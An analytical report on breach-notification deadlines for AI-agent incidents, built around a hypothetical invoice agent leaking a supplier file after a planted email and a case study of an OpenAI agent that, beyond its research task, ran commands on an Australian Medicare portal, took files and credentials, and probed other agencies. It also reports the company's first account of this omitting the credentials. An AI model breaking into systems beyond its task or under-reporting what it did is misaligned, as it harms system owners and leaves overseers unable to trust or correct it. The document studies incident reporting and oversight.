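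Once the rule takes effect, covered organisations will have 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The 72 hours will start when the organisation reasonably believes a reportable incident has occurred. This standard sounds close to the EDPB's "reasonable certainty" but may be met earlier, for example when the vendor's analyst has seen the strange message but not yet opened the attachment.

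It is not clear which organisations CISA's final rule on cyber incident reporting will cover or what their reports must contain. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October post by the law firm Wiley, says the draft is not public and that CISA may or may not have changed much in response to criticism. Businesses had asked for a narrower scope and less duplication of existing rules. *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (Federal News Network, 2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as saying that "a lot of attention" has gone into aligning the rule with existing requirements.

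### Which clocks run for the supplier file

The invoice company is the controller because it decided to keep the supplier contacts and to let an agent use them. The vendor is a processor as long as it handles the data only on the company's instructions. If the vendor runs the agent on another developer's model, that developer is usually a further processor, which reports a breach to the vendor, and the vendor reports it to the company. A vendor that also used the company's emails to train its own products would be a controller for that use, with its own duty to report breaches to the authority.

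The agent's disclosure of the file was a breach because it was unauthorised, even though nobody broke into a system and the agent had valid permissions to send the file. The EDPB treats even an employee's misdirected email as a possible breach.

| Duty | Does its clock run? |
|---|---|
| Vendor tells the company (GDPR) | Yes, from Monday at 15:00, without undue delay |
| Company tells the authority (GDPR) | Yes, from Tuesday at 10:00 to Friday at 10:00 |
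| Company tells the sole traders (GDPR) | Only if the risk to them is high |
| NIS2 | Probably not for the company. The vendor may be in a listed sector, but the incident would have to be significant |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Possibly for the vendor, if the agent is a product the Act covers and the weakness counts as a vulnerability |
| US securities rule | Only if the company files with the regulator and finds the leak material, which is unlikely |
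| HIPAA | No, because the file contains no patient data |
| Australian scheme | Only if the Privacy Act covers the company and serious harm is likely |
| AI Act, SB 53 and RAISE Act | No |

The company should report to the authority, because it would be hard to call a risk unlikely. A fraudster who has a sole trader's name, address and account number can send the company a convincing invoice, or pose as the company and ask the trader for money. Whether the risk is high is more debatable. Under the Digital Omnibus, the company would have to report only if the risk is high, and the deadline would be Saturday at 10:00.

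The vendor took 19 hours to pass on what it knew. The GDPR sets no fixed deadline for processors, so this may or may not count as undue delay. If the vendor had waited a week, it would probably have broken its duty to notify the company without undue delay, but the company's 72-hour period would still have started only when the vendor told it. The company can set a fixed deadline in the contract, for example by requiring the vendor to report suspected leaks within 12 hours.

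The contract should also require the vendor to supply the logs. If the logs link the planted email, the outgoing message and the file, the company can say by Friday how many people are affected. Without them, it may have to report that it doesn't know how much data was sent or who received it.

### Leaks that start no clock

The time between an exposure and the report to the authority has three parts:

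T = D + A + N

where *D* is the time until somebody detects a problem, *A* is the time from detection to legal awareness, and *N* is the time from awareness to the report. The GDPR sets a figure only for *N*. In the example, *D* is about four days, *A* is 23 hours and *N* is at most three days, so the authority may hear about the leak eight days after it happened, with everyone on time. If detection had taken 60 days, the total would have been about 64 days, and a change from 72 to 96 hours would have made it 65.

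The EDPB notes that the GDPR requires controllers to have measures to establish immediately whether a breach has taken place, so a controller that never checks what its agent sends may be breaking its security duties. But an authority can enforce those duties only once it learns of the leak.

With AI agents, it can be unclear whether a company is aware of an exposure that only its software has detected. Suppose monitoring software flagged the outgoing file at 09:04 on Thursday and nobody read the alert until Monday. Under the EDPB's test, somebody has to be reasonably certain that a breach occurred, and an unread alert suggests that nobody was. An authority could respond that a company can't delegate monitoring to software and then disclaim what the software found. HIPAA's reasonable-diligence test would handle this case better, because a diligent organisation would have read the alert.

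The GDPR's notification deadlines don't apply to leaks that contain no personal data. If the file had listed only company names, shared mailboxes and agreed prices, the company would not have had to report the leak under the GDPR, even though the prices might be valuable to a competitor. NIS2 and the securities rule can cover such data, but only if the consequences are serious enough. For most suppliers, the best protection is a contract that requires the company to tell them about a leak.

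The line between personal and other data also produces odd results when an agent changes records instead of leaking them. If a fraudster gets the agent to replace a sole trader's account number, that is an unauthorised alteration of personal data, which the company may have to report. If the fraudster has the agent replace the packaging supplier's account number instead, there is probably nothing to report because the supplier is incorporated, even though the fraudster has taken $40,000.

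There is a wider gap when an agent breaks into somebody else's system, because none of the rules in the two tables clearly requires the agent's developer to tell the system's owner. The general rules mostly put the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data or suffers the incident, and the AI laws require developers to report to governments. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. An owner that misses an intrusion may have to rely on the developer to disclose it voluntarily. This issue reached Australia's prime minister after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal.

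The notification deadline for the owner of the affected system has not started to run, because the owner does not know about the exposure, even though the developer may have a complete record of what the agent took. A duty on developers to tell owners promptly would start that deadline and let owners warn their users. Developers might object that they would be confessing to a possible crime or inviting a lawsuit. But those risks are also why they might stay silent without a duty, so the objection is more of an argument for having one.

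### Early notice or complete notice

People who want longer deadlines argue that a report due after three days contains too little information. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB and EDPS Back Digital Omnibus Simplification* says 96 hours would give controllers more time to gather facts, assess the breach and decide whether they have to report it. An early report can also be wrong, and writing it takes time from the people trying to contain the leak.

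Hickman, quoted by the law firm White & Case (2026), welcomes the one-day extension but expects it to make "very little difference" for most companies, because first reports will still be very general and the details will follow later. This is a fair criticism, but it also weakens the complaint that 72 hours is too short, since nobody expects the first report to be complete.

The EDPB's guidelines give several reasons for reporting early. Prompt reporting encourages a controller to contain the breach and recover the data. It also lets the authority advise on whether to warn the people affected while a warning can still help them. Under the guidelines, a controller faces no penalty for reporting an incident that it later finds was not a breach.

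CISA wants reports for a different reason, which is that they help it connect incidents that look separate and warn other likely targets. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, says in Mascellino's article, "One organization's detection is another's protection." This is especially true of planted emails, because an attack that works on one company's agent often works on others that run the same model. An early report containing only the text of the email could help another company the same afternoon, even if the first company doesn't yet know which files it lost.

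Investors can do little with the news that something may have happened, and they might sell shares for no good reason. This supports waiting for a finding of materiality, as the securities rule does. Patients need to know which records leaked. People can also learn to ignore frequent vague warnings. Australia's government cited this "notification fatigue" as one reason for limiting its scheme to serious harm.

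The best time to send a notice depends on who receives it and what they can do with it. Authorities and security agencies can use a rough report and correct it later, so they should get one early. The EDPB has drafted a common form that should make early reporting easier. It has predefined fields and was open for public comment until 5 August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts common data breach notification template for GDPR compliance*. For the public, accuracy matters more than speed, unless people can protect themselves by acting at once.

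The 300 sole traders can do so. They need to know that somebody may impersonate the company, and the company can tell them this on Tuesday without knowing who took the file or whether anything else is missing. An overcautious warning could also do harm. If the company tells all 1,200 suppliers that their bank details may have leaked, dozens may open new accounts and email the new numbers, making a fraudster's request to change an account much harder to spot. In the warning, the company should list exactly which details were in the file and explain that it will phone suppliers on the number it already has before it changes any account.

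## The Medicare portal breach: how long each step of notification took

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The public heard about it 97 days later. In November, at a senator's request, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline based on these documents, from which most of the delays can be measured.

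| Australian Eastern Standard Time | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | At least 29 days |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff see the email | 35.5 hours |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw | 4 days |
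| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the breach | 4 days |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 5 days |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days and the government for 14.

Press reports disagree about when the breach happened. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), says Albanese gave the date as 18 July. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that he said 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when the agent got in. The tabled documents support 19 June in Australia, and OpenAI also places the breach in June, so "July" is probably a mistake. A breach on 18 July would mean that OpenAI documented it after 25 days instead of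 54.

Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) includes one day too many for a similar reason. It counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The gap is 83 days when both dates are given in the same time zone, whether American or Australian.

### What the agent did

OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. It was supposed to use published statistics. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a site where anyone can request reports on health spending.

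There it found that the server would run commands sent through the public reporting form without requiring an account or password. OpenAI says the agent was still looking for the spending figures at that point. It had exceeded its task without any outsider manipulating it.

OpenAI and the government both say the agent did not reach individual patient records. It did get non-public files. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since been made public.

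OpenAI changed its account of what else the agent had done. Its email of 10 September said that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. It also said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. By late September, the company had included credentials among the things the agent retrieved, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). The difference matters because a server's owner needs to change any credentials that an intruder has seen.

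The later statement also covered three other bodies. OpenAI's agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system and had obtained configuration data and job logs through a public crime-mapping tool in New South Wales. They had also tried to bypass access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but failed.

### OpenAI's account and the government's criticism

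OpenAI apologised on 28 September. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admits that the access was unauthorised and that the company should have responded better, and describes the breach as "a new kind of cyber incident". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, answered questions from a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October, where OpenAI conceded that it had botched its handling of the breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

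Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to give notice and had done so in an unacceptable way. Marles was more concerned about the agent's behaviour. He said it had got past the portal's defences without anyone asking it to.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), finds the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but calls the company's engagement since then constructive. It also finds that the government's procedures suit malicious attacks and were not designed to identify an incident like this one. Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate helped to conduct the review, so it is not an independent judgement of their response, though their involvement, if anything, makes its criticism of the government's procedures more credible.

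### Which legal duties applied

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell Services Australia about the breach. The agent apparently took no personal information, and even if it had, Australia's data breach scheme would have put the duty to notify on Services Australia, which didn't know about the breach.

California's law for frontier developers would have helped little. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, state officials said that even the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the law's reporting threshold, and the Medicare breach appears to have been less serious. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but a report to a European regulator would not have fixed the vulnerability in the Australian server.

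Whether the access itself was a crime is a separate question. Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face charges.

### Up to 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI began reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs, of which there were billions, and found the Medicare breach in August. According to the documents, the security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so it may have known somewhat earlier.

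During the run, only OpenAI could have stopped the agent from the agent's side, because it controlled the agent's network access and had the right to end the run. Software that monitored outgoing traffic might have detected that an agent given a research task had begun sending commands to a government server and writing files there. A simpler measure would have been to allow the agent only to download published pages. A list of approved addresses would not have been enough to enforce this, because the commands went through the same public form that produced the reports.

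Detecting the Medicare breach in June would have been more useful than apologizing for it earlier. The breach came 22 days before the Hugging Face break-in started, so if someone at OpenAI had understood it at the time, the company would have had three weeks to restrict its other agents.

Services Australia could also have caught the intrusion, since the commands ran on its server. Albanese said the inquiry would look at why Australian agencies did not detect it. That failure is uncomfortable for the government because a criminal who found the same flaw would not have reported it.

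### At least 29 days before OpenAI gave notice

The next delay is harder to excuse. By 12 August, OpenAI had a record of the breach, but Services Australia did not know about it. The agent had not needed a password to get in, so anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

An email on 13 August with the server's address, the time of the intrusion and a phone number would have let Services Australia start its own investigation four weeks earlier. OpenAI was also examining several other cases, and a company may reasonably want to check its facts before it tells a foreign government that it has broken into a server. But the notice was still incomplete after a month of checking, and credentials were added later.

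A 72-hour legal deadline starting on 12 August would have removed most of this delay, but not the earlier one. OpenAI's notice would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before the actual email and 57 days after the breach.

OpenAI held the decision right throughout this period, because nobody outside the company knew there was a decision to make. It would have helped to have a named person on duty every day with authority to notify an affected organisation without first getting agreement from lawyers, communications staff and executives. Those people have good reasons to want more time, but if each of them can delay the notice, it won't go out until they have all agreed.

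As with a pause button, more people should be able to send a first notice than to decide that no notice is needed. At the invoice company, the IT administrator could warn a supplier about a suspected leak immediately, but saying nothing would require approval from both the finance manager and someone outside the finance department. Wrongly staying silent can leave the supplier exposed for months, which is worse than the awkward phone call that follows a mistaken warning.

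### Whether software could send the first notice

If a monitor can detect that an agent has run commands on somebody else's server, it already has most of the information needed for a first notice: the server's address, the time and the requests the agent sent. Ordinary code could put these into a short message without relying on the agent's account of what it did.

Fully automatic notices, however, would produce many false alarms at scale. A monitor that raised a false alarm in only one run in a million would send a thousand mistaken notices for every billion runs, and recipients would soon ignore the notices. Fraudsters could also imitate them, and a security team that used an agent to sort its inbox would be giving that agent untrusted input. A notice that explains how to exploit a flaw can also do damage if it reaches the wrong person.

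One compromise is to have the software write the notice and give the duty officer 24 hours to send it, correct it, or stop it and record why. If the officer does nothing, the software sends a minimal version that includes when the contact happened and whom to call, but not the method, because sending is usually the safe default for a warning. This works only if the monitor catches the intrusion and the officer has enough colleagues to get through the false alarms. False alarms are not much of an objection, though, once a company has investigated and written up a breach, as OpenAI had by 12 August.

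### Two weeks inside government

OpenAI sent its email to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and called the matter a "security vulnerability". The staff who opened it therefore had some reason to treat it like any other tip from a researcher, although OpenAI wrote in the email that its own model had already used the flaw.

The first delay was at the inbox. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but staff checked this inbox only once a day. They found the email at 2.12 p.m. on Friday. Staff checking at the same time on Thursday should have found it within 12 hours of its arrival, so it seems that they either missed it or didn't look. Routing the inbox to the operations centre would have helped. A direct contact would also have helped, and OpenAI could have got one by phoning the agency or the Australian Signals Directorate,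 as a company should when it has just broken into a server.

Staff started to triage the report on Friday, began validating the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday, 15 September, the day the Australian Signals Directorate was also told, according to Novaknown. Work to secure the system was under way by Monday, rightly before anyone had finished validating the flaw.

The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing until about 19 September. Services Australia's security managers were in the best position to escalate the report, but they had treated it as a technical flaw in one system. A written rule could have settled on Friday afternoon whether to escalate it. The rule would require staff to tell the coordinator the same day if an outside organisation admits that its system has run commands on a government server,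 even if staff have not reproduced the flaw. Limiting the rule to admissions would keep the coordinator from being overwhelmed by tips from the public, since admissions are rare and need less checking than accusations.

The slow escalation delayed the question of which other government systems OpenAI's agents had entered. It probably did not leave the server open for longer, since technical staff were already working on it.

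The last five days are the easiest to defend. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email, twelve days earlier, so the government could perhaps have become confident sooner. But patients did not need to take any precautions, and publishing details of the flaw before the portal closed could have helped an attacker. It was up to ministers to decide whether to go public, though OpenAI could have forced the decision. In the tabled messages, staff worried that the company would announce the breach first.

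### The New South Wales flood data

Notification took longer in an earlier Australian case that did not involve an agent. In March 2025, a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded to ChatGPT a spreadsheet about people who had applied to a housing programme for flood victims. It contained names, addresses, phone numbers and some health information. The authority disclosed this in October 2025, almost seven months later, and said up to 3,000 people might be affected.

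The contractor knew from the start that the file had gone to ChatGPT, but may not have known that uploading it was a breach. The authority held the data and was already required by state law to notify people about breaches. Even so, the warning took more than twice as long as the one about the Medicare portal.

The delay also mattered more to the flood victims, whose phone numbers and health details may have leaked, because they could not watch for fraudulent calls until somebody told them. The Medicare portal held totals and averages, so the server's administrator most needed an early warning.

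### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, six days after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI announced a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models misbehave. It published six reports on concerning behaviour from the previous six months alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The scheme covers models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, according to the Associated Press. Fried and Sabin (2026) noted in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was also introducing a process for reporting safety problems internally.

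An internal reporting process could shorten the first delay in the Medicare case, if employees who notice odd behaviour use it. Public reports are useful to researchers and other developers, but the owner of a breached system needs a private warning first, with more detail. Australians learned of the Medicare breach from their prime minister, eight days after the framework appeared.

The framework also lets the company control its own disclosures. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. GovAI similarly complains that investigations have been voluntary and limited in scope, and that they left important questions about the Hugging Face break-in unanswered.

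OpenAI says it has also added network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls on agents' live access to the internet. These measures address the 54 days more directly than any reporting scheme could.

### Australia's planned legislation

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review sets neither a reporting rule nor a start date. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Until then, a developer in OpenAI's position would have about as much freedom to delay notification as OpenAI had.

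Other measures address the government's own weaknesses. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that ministers ordered departments to assess the security of outdated computer systems. The review recommends better information sharing between technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, and suggests exchanging staff with AI companies, which might give each side a contact at the other.

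Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government is also weighing a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has one for foreign bribery, which makes a company liable for bribes paid on its behalf unless it had adequate procedures to prevent them. A similar offence for AI agents would avoid the difficulty of proving that anyone at OpenAI intended the breach.

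If Parliament created such an offence without a reporting duty, developers would have another reason to stay silent. The law could offset this by treating a company that reports within days more leniently than one that waits a month.
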